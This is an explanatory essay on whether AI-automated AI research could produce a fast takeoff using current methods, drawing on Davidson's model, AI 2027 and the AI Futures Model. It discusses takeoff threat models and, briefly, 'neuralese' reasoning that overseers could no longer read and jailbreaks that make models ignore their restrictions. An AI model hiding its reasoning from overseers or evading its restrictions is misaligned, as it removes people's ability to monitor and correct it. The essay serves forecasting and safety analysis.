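# Can AI research automated by AI cause a fast takeoff without a new architecture?

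## Why steady scaling was expected to bring a slow takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. A takeoff is slow or fast depending on how much calendar time this takes. People care about the difference mostly because a slow takeoff gives more warning. If very capable systems arrive over ten years, a government can pass laws, run tests and change its mind, which it mostly could not do in ten weeks.

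For a long time, views about the speed of takeoff went together with views about where progress would come from. Those who expected AI to improve by scaling, meaning more computing power applied to much the same methods, tended to expect a slow takeoff. Those who expected a fast one usually had in mind the discovery of a new kind of algorithm far better than existing methods. With automated AI research, takeoff could be fast even if the methods stay much the same. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest that preliminary evidence leaves room for this. They contrast it with the "rapid but largely steady progress" of the last few years.

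### Compute, efficiency and smooth curves

The leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers through training, in which the program makes a prediction about a piece of data, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make that prediction slightly better, and the process repeats a vast number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and, because the totals are enormous, express it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

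Scaling laws describe how a model improves with more compute. In 2020 researchers published curves showing that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute grows. The curves are roughly power laws, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining error. Developers can therefore train small models to forecast how a large one will perform. But the curve depends on the kind of network. Byrnes (2025) points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that the 2020 curves for the older LSTM and the now standard transformer differ.

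People ultimately care about a model's skills rather than its prediction error, and particular skills can appear rather abruptly while the error falls smoothly. The research organisation Forethought compares two OpenAI models in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet GPT-2 mostly babbled, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation, translate and write working code. So the claim that capability rises smoothly with scale has to mean something like an average over many skills, and it is looser than the scaling laws themselves.

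Better methods are the other source of progress. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation it takes to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a new training method gets the same result from half the computation. Forethought relies most on the research group Epoch's estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower measure, the training computation needed to match GPT-2's prediction error. It reports a 700-fold fall from 2019 to 2026, which means efficiency doubled roughly every nine months, close to Epoch's estimate. Both estimates leave out improvements that make a model more useful without reducing the computation needed to train it, and Forethought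 thinks those may have mattered even more.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the example of one operation run with 2025 software being worth ten run with 2020 software. The measure puts hardware and algorithmic improvements on one scale. If the physical compute used for the largest training run quadrupled every year and algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 2.5, effective compute would grow tenfold a year.

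### Intelligence explosions

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) started from Good's argument and asked how a mind's rate of improvement changes when it uses its thinking to improve its thinking.

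Put that way, "unquestionably" is too strong, for two reasons that Cunningham and colleagues give. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the process may run short of inputs that intelligence does not supply, such as chips or data. In either case, AI systems would keep improving AI systems, but progress would slow. Recursive self-improvement, the usual name for AI systems contributing to better AI systems, could therefore lead to faster or slower progress. The outcome depends on how quickly research gets harder compared with how quickly the research workforce grows.

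A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by better software alone, while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Nobody expects chips to stay fixed, but the assumption isolates the part of the feedback loop that could move fastest. Chan and colleagues note that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

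Authors define "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues use it to mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker case in which AI is enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs.

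Progress can be very fast without accelerating. Suppose automation made research run twelve times faster and the pace then stopped rising. A year of progress would take a month, which is an explosion in Chan's sense, but progress would no longer be accelerating. Now suppose instead that each doubling of efficiency took 10% less time than the one before, starting from eight months. The doublings would take 8 months, then 7.2, then about 6.5, and infinitely many of them would fit into 80 months. Efficiency would become infinite in under seven years, though only in the formula. Cunningham and colleagues think the strength of the feedback would probably change along the way, and add that even a temporary spurt would be notable.

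### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano on speed

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the speed of the transition in 2008, in front of thousands of blog readers. One of those readers was Scott Alexander, who recalls the exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries and every invention gives others something to build on. The rival picture, as Byrnes describes it, had a small team build a system that would go from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little computing power, by improving itself. (Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people at essentially everything.)

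According to AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological change, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. Most of the scenarios now called fast are moderate by that standard.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano redefined slow takeoff in economic terms in his essay "Takeoff speeds". In a slow takeoff, world output will double over some four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. He argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good version, and that a worse version of human-level AI would have almost as big an impact. Somebody will therefore build the worse version first, and it will change the economy before anyone has human-level AI. Christiano thought the history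 of technology favoured this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. He argued that a cruder AI that improves itself slowly will come before one that improves itself quickly. The best counterexample he could find was the chimpanzee, a close relative of humans with nothing like their technology, which suggests that a small change in a brain can produce an enormous jump in ability. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers will work hard to make every intermediate AI useful.

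Even a slow takeoff would involve much faster growth than today's. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and the recent rate is about 3%. Christiano also expected AI capable of driving 50% annual growth to come years before AI capable of driving 100%. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* restates the test as a ratio between one doubling time and the next, and gives Christiano's best guess for that ratio as about two. If the ratio were exactly two and the first doubling took eight years, the next doublings would take 4, 2 and 1 years, and so on. These times sum to sixteen years, so if the pattern never broke, output would grow to infinity within sixteen years even in a textbook slow takeoff.

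According to the same report, world output doubled four times between about 1100 and 1913, and each doubling was two to three times as fast as the one before. Each of the five doublings since then was less than twice as fast as the one before. A doubling twice as fast as the last therefore has precedents, but there is no precedent for several in a row when doublings already take less than a decade.

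The French AI safety centre CeSIA says in its textbook that Christiano's slow curve is "by no means" slow. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander argues that on a chart of AI progress against time, the gradual takeoff is above the sudden one at every point, because early AI speeds up progress before the breakthrough that sets off the sudden takeoff. Christiano mainly disagreed with believers in a fast takeoff about what the world would be like just before very powerful AI arrived. He expected it to be in upheaval already, while they expected it to look much as it did in 2018.

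Christiano's argument establishes that weaker systems precede stronger ones and matter when they arrive. The estimate of "years" was a further judgement, because the argument alone does not determine how long each step lasts.

His measure also has a weakness, because it tracks world output, which may not reflect how fast AI is improving. Davidson's longer report separates the speed at which capabilities improve from the speed at which AI affects the world, and the two can diverge when regulation, caution or a shortage of equipment delays adoption. In a discussion of *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, an essay on AI's economic effects, one commenter used the same distinction to argue that weak economic effects are not evidence of a sudden takeoff, since a gradual one could also barely affect the economy. The distinction matters for automated research because AI companies use the relevant systems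 internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that a good deal of automation could happen with no outside visibility. An acceleration could therefore be well under way before it affected world output.

### The argument from scaling to slowness

Spelled out, the reasoning that ties scaling to a slow takeoff goes something like this.

1. Capability rises smoothly with effective compute.
2. A wide range of effective compute, several orders of magnitude, separates AI with large effects on the world from AI that far surpasses people.
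3. Effective compute grows at a steady pace, because chip supply and the number of human researchers do.
4. So the range takes years to cross, and people get years of warning.

The argument is reasonable, and it was a fair description of events while people did nearly all the research, but it has more than one weak point.

Byrnes thinks the smooth curve is the wrong curve, because he expects superintelligence to come from a different paradigm. It would learn more like the brain does and be built around what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack. He guesses that once such a system does anything impressive, superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research and arrive within two years, possibly almost immediately. He also guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train a human-level system. His main evidence is the human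 cortex. Its design is compact enough to fit in a genome, and the same design let people invent farming, computers and rockets.

Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies with a great deal of money at stake. He believes language models cannot reach superintelligence but says he will not argue for that belief in the essay, which therefore covers what would follow from a new paradigm more than whether one is coming. He also places himself in a small minority, estimating that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth, continuous path to superintelligence.

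He is useful on a different point, because he shows that two quite separate routes lead to a sharp takeoff. He borrows a rough formula from Bostrom:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. On Byrnes's view, a new paradigm makes recalcitrance collapse, so a sharp takeoff needs no extra effort. People who expect a sharp takeoff from language models accept that recalcitrance is high and rising steeply, but they think effort will rise even more steeply. The 2025 scenario AI 2027 takes this view. Byrnes allows up to 30 person-years of research, while AI 2027, by his reading, has millions of person-years, and in both cases the world changes radically over months. Steady scaling is a third case, in which effort and recalcitrance rise at roughly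 the same rate.

Language models could cause a fast takeoff by speeding up progress along the same smooth curve. The steady pace depended on inputs that cannot grow quickly, because chips need factories and researchers need to be born and educated. But a company could copy an AI that does research as well as an expert. Chan and colleagues estimate that if such systems cost about as much to run as today's, one leading developer's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands. The number of researchers would then depend on software and chips, and would grow with every gain in efficiency.

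This also answers Byrnes's challenge to people who expect a smooth takeoff. He argues that they can't claim every ingredient will be in place early, because something has to arrive slowly to limit the rate of progress. For steady scaling, the slow ingredients were chips and people. Automated research removes the shortage of people, but a fixed supply of chips might be enough on its own to keep takeoff slow.

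The expectation of a slow takeoff also depends on the distance between very useful AI and overwhelming AI, which people rarely state. If that distance is short, steady growth crosses it quickly even without automation. Davidson calculates that human effort alone would take only two or three years to cross two orders of magnitude of effective compute.

### Continuous is not the same as slow

Progress is continuous when a given increase in inputs brings no sudden jump in capability. It is slow when it takes a long time. Discussions often run the two together; the title of one forum essay, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, joins them in a single phrase. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially any cognitive task as well as a human professional.) CeSIA treats them as separate dimensions, and a little notation shows why.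 Write capability as a function of effective compute, K = f(E). Then, by the chain rule,

dK/dt = f′(E) × dE/dt

Scaling laws are evidence about the shape of the curve, f, but not about how fast anyone moves along it, dE/dt.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows 1,000-fold in three years, carrying AI from some level of capability to a much higher one. If it grew ten times faster, with each tenfold increase taking 36.5 days instead of a year, the same 1,000-fold increase would take about 110 days. AI would still pass through the same levels in the same order. A chart of capability against effective compute would therefore look the same, but the curve on a chart of capability against time would be ten times as steep.

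Faster growth also gives outsiders fewer chances to observe progress. Suppose a company releases a model every four months. At the ordinary pace, it releases nine models in those three years, each with a bit over twice the effective compute of the one before. At the faster pace, effective compute grows more than a thousandfold between one release and the next, so outsiders would see a jump even though f has none.

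That matters for safety because much of current practice is trial and error. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, tricks that get a language model to ignore its restrictions. When somebody finds one, the developer can fix it in the next version, which works as long as there is a next version before the stakes get too high. Davidson's longer report adds that a shorter timeline leaves less time for, among other things, safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, and for AI progress to spread beyond a few actors.

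Alexander compares this kind of takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, with no point much higher than its neighbours, but still too steep for anyone to want to ski down. He is correcting himself, since he had earlier called this sort of scenario a "slow" takeoff. Forethought also says explicitly that its analysis of a software intelligence explosion doesn't require discontinuous jumps, only ordinary improvements in AI software that feed back into AI research.

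Continuous progress is still useful when it is fast. If the scaling curve holds, developers can forecast roughly what a given amount of effective compute will bring, and weaker versions of a dangerous ability should appear before strong ones. The length of this warning in months depends on how quickly effective compute grows.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 report, written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), tries to work out how fast takeoff would be if developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up existing approaches, with no new algorithmic paradigm. Cunningham and colleagues cite it as an early formal model of takeoff. Davidson also co-wrote both the Forethought report and the paper by Chan and colleagues, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

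He starts measuring takeoff earlier than most. He defines it as the period from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Much of that period comes before AI has overtaken human researchers. He estimates its length by dividing the distance between those two levels of capability by the speed of progress.

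Davidson's best guess is that the gap spans four orders of magnitude of effective compute, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible. He acknowledges that the evidence is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and two more steps of that size might cover the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Human brain sizes suggest a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points. If that relationship held up to a brain ten times larger, the gain would be around 120 points, enough to cross the gap with one or two orders of magnitude. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic.

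To estimate how fast effective compute in the largest training run will grow, Davidson breaks it into three factors: software quality, hardware performance per dollar, and dollars spent. With rising human investment alone, effective compute at first grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Growth later falls to about 0.4, once a single training run can no longer use a growing share of the world's AI chips. At an average of 0.5 a year, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. Davidson then uses a fuller economic model, in which AI takes over a growing share of software research, hardware research and the wider economy as it improves.

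| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple sum, human investment only | about 8 |
| Fuller model, human investment only | about 12 |
| Fuller model with AI automation | about 5 |
| Median of many simulations with uncertain inputs | about 3 |

Automation shortens takeoff from twelve years to five. Davidson's summary table understates this effect by comparing eight years with five. The further drop to three years has other causes. In simulations where AGI is easy to build, the gap cannot be very wide, and in some of these, AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so much of it is already automated when takeoff begins. Takeoff lasts less than ten months in a tenth of the simulations and more than twelve years in another tenth.

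Hardware and spending grow throughout those three years, so they are not a software intelligence explosion. The simulations that finish within a year do so largely because companies concentrate the world's chips on one enormous training run. But the model does show that smooth scaling laws, gradual automation and diminishing returns to research are all compatible with a takeoff of a few years or less. Davidson also made a cautious assumption about software efficiency. He had it doubling only every two and a half years, compared with eight or nine months in the estimates above, and he noted that a more aggressive figure would speed up the takeoff. His dates look cautious too. The model's median year for AGI was 2043, and it had the surge of investment in AI starting around 2034, which Alexander, writing in 2023, already thought was far too late.

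What happens after AGI was not Davidson's main subject, but it comes closest to a takeoff driven by software. His best guess was that superintelligence would follow in less than a year, since AGI would multiply the research effort on software by more than ten. A worked example of his, which Alexander reproduces, shows how the numbers could get so short:

- Suppose 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software in two years. One doubling then costs 40,000 researcher-years.
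- Research gets harder, so let the cost be a hundred times greater by the time AGI arrives. That makes 4 million researcher-years.
- Training an AI takes far more computation than running one. A developer that had just trained AGI over four months, and gave a tenth of the same computing power to running copies, could on Davidson's assumptions run 100 million of them.

Four million researcher-years divided among 100 million researchers is about two weeks. Davidson rounds it up to a month.

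The calculation allows generously for ideas getting harder to find, but it leaves out the difficulty of splitting one research programme among 100 million workers and the chips they would need to test their ideas. Davidson's full model includes both as adjustable settings, and when Alexander tried the interactive version, he found that extreme values of either could prevent the explosion. His impression was that those values did not match what economists observe in the real economy. But he added that 100 million disembodied researchers would be an unusual workforce, and might be slowed in ways that no ordinary one has been.

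## How AI 2027 gets from automated coding to superintelligence

Davidson's two-week figure did not account for crowded research teams or a shortage of chips for testing ideas. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, comes with a forecast meant to account for both. The main text is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. AI takes over OpenBrain's programming in March 2027 and the rest of its research by late summer, and in December the company has superintelligence.

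*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) covers those last nine months. It takes the arrival of automated coding in March 2027 as given and estimates how long superintelligence would then take if training compute stopped growing. The median estimate is about a year. Lifland later said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the forecast came late in the project and mostly explained what the team already thought. It influenced the spacing of events in the story, but the team did not derive the plot from it.

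### From human years to calendar months

The forecast has four milestones. The first, a superhuman coder, does any coding job in AI research as well as the company's best programmer, but 30 times as fast and at lower cost. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 copies for every human researcher it employs. People still decide which experiments to run. The second, a superhuman AI researcher, meets the same standard for all of AI research, including those decisions.

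On a logarithmic scale of skill, a superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. Artificial superintelligence has about the same lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long OpenBrain's researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next with no AI help and no extra hardware. They also estimate a progress multiplier for each milestone, which is how many weeks of unaided software progress the researchers would make in one week with that AI.

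| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | Median calendar time to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | about 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | about 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | about 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that going from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one would take 19 years of research at the 2025 pace. They assume the field will have done about ten years of research at that pace when AI first matches OpenBrain's median researcher. People alone would need five more years to reach a superhuman researcher, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The gap from superhuman to superintelligent is defined as twice as large, so the total must be multiplied by 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to 33.75.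 The difference is 18.75 years, which they round to 19.

At a multiplier of 25, 19 years of research takes nine months. At 250, it takes four weeks. The AI improves along the way, so the answer lies in between. If the multiplier rises exponentially as the research gets done, the calendar time is

19/25 × (1 − 25/250) ÷ ln(250/25) ≈ 0.30 years

That is just under four months, which matches the median of AI 2027's simulation. The same formula gives 0.16 years for the last step, which also matches AI 2027's figure. For the first step it gives 0.40 years, which falls to roughly 0.3 after allowing for the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

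The 80% interval around the 19-year median runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and the one around the 95-year median runs from 2.4 to a million. In calendar terms, superintelligence could come in June 2027 or after 2100. Much of this uncertainty comes from a few guesses compounding. If people needed ten years instead of five to get from the median researcher to the superhuman one, Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula would give 60 years instead of 19, and eleven months instead of four.

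### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland project that 5% of OpenBrain's chips could run a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human researchers, each working at 30 times human speed. This provides labor equivalent to 1.5 million top researchers, but research goes only 25 times faster. The forecast's research speedup multipliers therefore include most of its allowance for limited computing power and diminishing returns from adding researchers.

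AI 2027 first estimates how much superhuman coders would speed up AI research. They might write code 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and work out what the results mean. The gain would come from using limited chips better. The company could temporarily devote all its chips to its most urgent project, which might speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Running smaller experiments might contribute another factor of 1.2 to 2, and catching bugs before they ruin a run might contribute about the same. After a few smaller adjustments, including a deduction because copies of one system share blind spots, AI 2027 gets an overall speedup of 5.8 and settles on 5.

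The same method gave 417 for a superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this felt too high and relied on two other methods.

One of these starts from how much researchers depend on computing power. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for people at leading companies, whose experiments are bigger, and extrapolated to 22% with a thirtieth of the compute. (Their formula gives 26%, but the difference hardly matters.) Someone who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought, so progress speeds up by a factor of 30 × 0.22, or about 7. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies this by 3, and making all of them as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. Lack of diversity cuts the result by about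 half, to 26.

The other method uses a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They guessed that 30 copies of every colleague, each 30 times as fast, would speed up overall AI progress about fivefold. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that estimate, because only about half of past progress came from software, and multiplied by the same 2.5 to get 24. They called the agreement between 26 and 24 surprising, but it is less surprising given that both results include the factor of 2.5.

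That factor comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely with its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed with its median researchers. A factor of 3.25 came from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. AI 2027 places a superintelligent researcher two of these median-to-best steps above the best human, so it squares the survey's 3.25 to get about ten, which raises the research speedup from 25 to 250.

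### How much the story depends on new methods

The forecast holds training compute fixed, but in the story OpenBrain's compute keeps growing at its normal pace. Because compute doesn't speed up, overall progress in June is only about five times as fast when software progress is ten times as fast. OpenBrain also decides to keep training its existing model instead of starting giant new training runs. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from software.

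But AI 2027 includes two algorithmic breakthroughs in March 2027. One is a training procedure called iterated distillation and amplification. A model first works on problems with far more time, tools or parallel copies than usual. The developer then trains a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeats the process. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo this way. Extending the procedure to tasks without a clear right answer would be an advance, but it would not change the network's architecture.

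The other breakthrough, "neuralese", does change the network. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Within each step, information passes through the layers from first to last, but only the chosen token, which holds about 17 bits, returns to the first layer for the next step. A model that reasons at length must therefore write out its reasoning as text. Neuralese instead sends back a list of several thousand numbers, which could hold more than 1,000 times as much information as a token. People could no longer read the reasoning directly.

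In the narrow sense, this is a new architecture, since it adds a loop that standard transformers lack. It might also shift the scaling curve, just as the 2020 curves differed between transformers and LSTMs, which also had loops. But it is still a change within deep learning. The developer trains the same sort of network on the same chips, and researchers at Meta published a version of the idea in 2024. According to AI 2027, the leading companies had probably not used it because such a model can't learn from all the tokens of a text in parallel, which makes training less efficient. AI 2027 also allows that the first AI systems to automate research may still think mostly in English.

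The order of events matters more for whether a fast takeoff needs a new architecture. OpenBrain's AI is already tripling the speed of algorithmic progress in January, two months before either breakthrough, and thousands of copies of it then help find the new methods. By September, their successors are making a year's worth of progress every week and are about to reach the limits of their own paradigm.

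Kokotajlo and Lifland likewise give a 30% chance that getting from an automated coder to an automated researcher requires solving a scientific problem, which might take an architecture that can learn from less data. They guess that people would need 2 to 15 years to solve it without automated coders, and less time with them. They also think that architectures much more efficient than neural networks probably exist, and that superintelligent researchers could look for them. So in the scenario, current methods start the acceleration, but reaching superintelligence quickly may depend on what the automated researchers discover.

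### Criticism and replies

Kokotajlo and Lifland agree with the most obvious criticism of the forecast, that it is largely guesswork, and they added a disclaimer saying so in December 2025. They argue that there isn't enough evidence to forecast takeoff any other way. Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years were the weakest part of the forecast, because it is hard even to know how to ask anyone about them.

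The length of the step depends more on the guess for the starting multiplier than on the guess for the taste gap, because most of the calendar time passes early, while the AI is still relatively slow. If the taste gap were 2 instead of 3.25, the multiplier would climb from 25 to 100 rather than to 250, but the step would lengthen only from under four months to about five. If the multiplier climbed from 10 to 100, the step would take nine months. The simulation treats the multipliers as known numbers, which the authors list as a limitation.

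Three outside forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a median of one year for this step, about three times AI 2027's estimate. If the whole takeoff took three times as long as AI 2027 forecasts, it would last around three years, which is still short by most standards.

Some critics object that tasks AI can't speed up will limit the overall speedup. If one such task takes 10% of researchers' time, they argue, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this treats the list of tasks as fixed. An AI that chose much better experiments could more than double progress without running any experiment faster. The reply is sound, but it depends on research taste having a lot of room to improve. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the best possible taste is at least 1,000 times as productive as the best human's. Their main reason is that the differences between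 people show no sign of levelling off at the top, which is weak evidence about taste beyond the human range.

Other criticism concerned the separate forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive. Lifland credits two critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, with finding real problems in it, though he rejects titotal's view that such exercises have little value. The authors have since corrected one error, the assumption that an AI that doubled the speed of research would double the rate of software progress for as long as it ran. This ignored the fact that easy discoveries run out. Lifland's example is an AI that makes research a million times faster but achieves almost nothing because algorithms are already near their limits when it arrives. The takeoff forecast avoids this mistake because it compares people and AI working on the same remaining problems.

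The year 2027, which drew the most attention, was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo was going by an intuition that AI was already very good at most things apart from long tasks with many steps, and that companies had not yet done much to train it on those. The later forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive drew on a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. It had been doubling every few months. Lifland expects the doublings to get easier because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Such a curve shoots up at some date, but that date cannot be determined from past data. The interviewer suggested that someone with other intuitions could fit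 the same data and get 2045, and Lifland called this an unavoidable problem. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the scenario, an AI Futures Project author replied that they had given weight to both exponential and faster-than-exponential curves, and that new results were already above the plain exponential.

Newspapers later reported that the authors had postponed their prediction of doom. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) replied that they had never been confident in 2027. They considered it one of the most likely years, but the dates by which they saw a 50% chance were later. At publication, those dates were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The clarification is fair, but putting a year in the scenario's title was bound to cause confusion.

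If automated coding arrived later, that would not by itself make the takeoff slower, because the takeoff forecast takes the arrival date as given. But Lifland thinks a later start and a slower takeoff go together. Early automated coding would suggest that new capabilities need relatively little compute and research, in which case the remaining steps to superintelligence probably need relatively little too. Kokotajlo is less sure, because a later takeoff would begin with far more chips.

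### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced both forecasts with a single simulation in three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder, since it doesn't require the extra speed and number of copies. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without people until it reaches superintelligence or progress stalls for lack of compute.

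Full coding automation now came three to five years later than in the old model. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The earlier date assumes that time-horizon doublings get easier; with a plain exponential, the old model gave September 2028. The project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

- about two years because AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated, partly through correcting the error about easy discoveries
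- about one year from slower growth in compute and staff
- about one year from counting experimental compute as an input, alongside labour
- about one year from new estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow.

More of the change came from fixing the model than from new evidence about AI.

For takeoff, the main change is that research taste is central. Faster coding helps less and less once experiments have to wait for chips. Lifland recalled that, in the model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15 times. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so an AI with five times better taste makes five times as much progress on the same chips.

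Whether taste alone can sustain an acceleration depends on two numbers, M and β. Suppose software becomes ten times as efficient. The AI's taste improves too, which multiplies research effort by 10^M. But ideas also get harder to find, so the next tenfold gain requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 10^β. If M is greater than β, research effort grows faster than the difficulty, and each gain takes less time than the last. This is the same condition as r above 1, with software quality measured by the research it can do.

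The project estimates β from the history of AI progress since about 2012. It estimates M from surveys of how much better top researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, and from data on how quickly AI has moved through the human range at other skills. Nobody had measured that speed for research taste.

This result implies slower acceleration than the earlier forecast, in which each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model with Lifland's median settings, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if research taste is the only thing improving. If the first doubling took two months, ten doublings would take six and a half months at the old ratio and more than four years at the new one.

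But the uncertainty is still wide. The doublings speed up in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the old forecast. The full model also includes growth in compute and some further gains from coding, so takeoff is faster than it would be with taste alone.

In 26% of Lifland's simulations, AI went from automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and in 43% within three years. His own forecast raises these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Some of the fast takeoffs in his forecast are therefore not driven by software alone. Kokotajlo said he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than better estimates of the model's parameters.

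### Revisions in 2026

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons were doubling faster than either had assumed, and coding agents had become much more useful. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

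Lifland told the AI Futures Project's readers in the comments why he and Kokotajlo still differed. He thought an automated coder would need to complete 125-year tasks 80% of the time, while Kokotajlo required only one-year tasks. This moved the date by just 14 months, because doublings in task length get easier in the model, so the last ones take less time. Lifland said that by far the most important setting for takeoff was how quickly AI improves at research taste. Kokotajlo set it at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Changing only that number in Kokotajlo's version lengthened the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

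AXRP published its interview with Lifland in August 2026, although he seems to have recorded it before the April update. His median for the same stretch was two years, and he gave a one-in-five chance that it would take about ten years or longer. He considered slower takeoffs plausible but less pressing, because people would have time to respond. He expected a very fast takeoff, if one happened, to come mostly from research taste, and he wanted someone to measure how quickly AI acquires it.

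In its August update, the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks that test research taste and have checkable answers. Lifland raised his setting for the speed of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3, which makes takeoff faster.

The update also added two ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo guessed that AI makes programmers twice as fast today and would make them twenty times as fast at full automation, and that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to spring 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found encouraging, but this agreement is limited support because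 the same people chose the inputs to each.

They also judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027. That estimate covers only the period before the takeoff, so it can't confirm the takeoff itself. In the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, governments agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

One change in August, however, slowed the typical simulated takeoff somewhat and made the fastest ones less likely. Earlier versions of the model let a software improvement take effect at once, but the AI Futures Project now simulates the training run that a company needs before a better method produces a better AI. To allow for delays that the model may still be missing, a third forecaster on the project also set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations.

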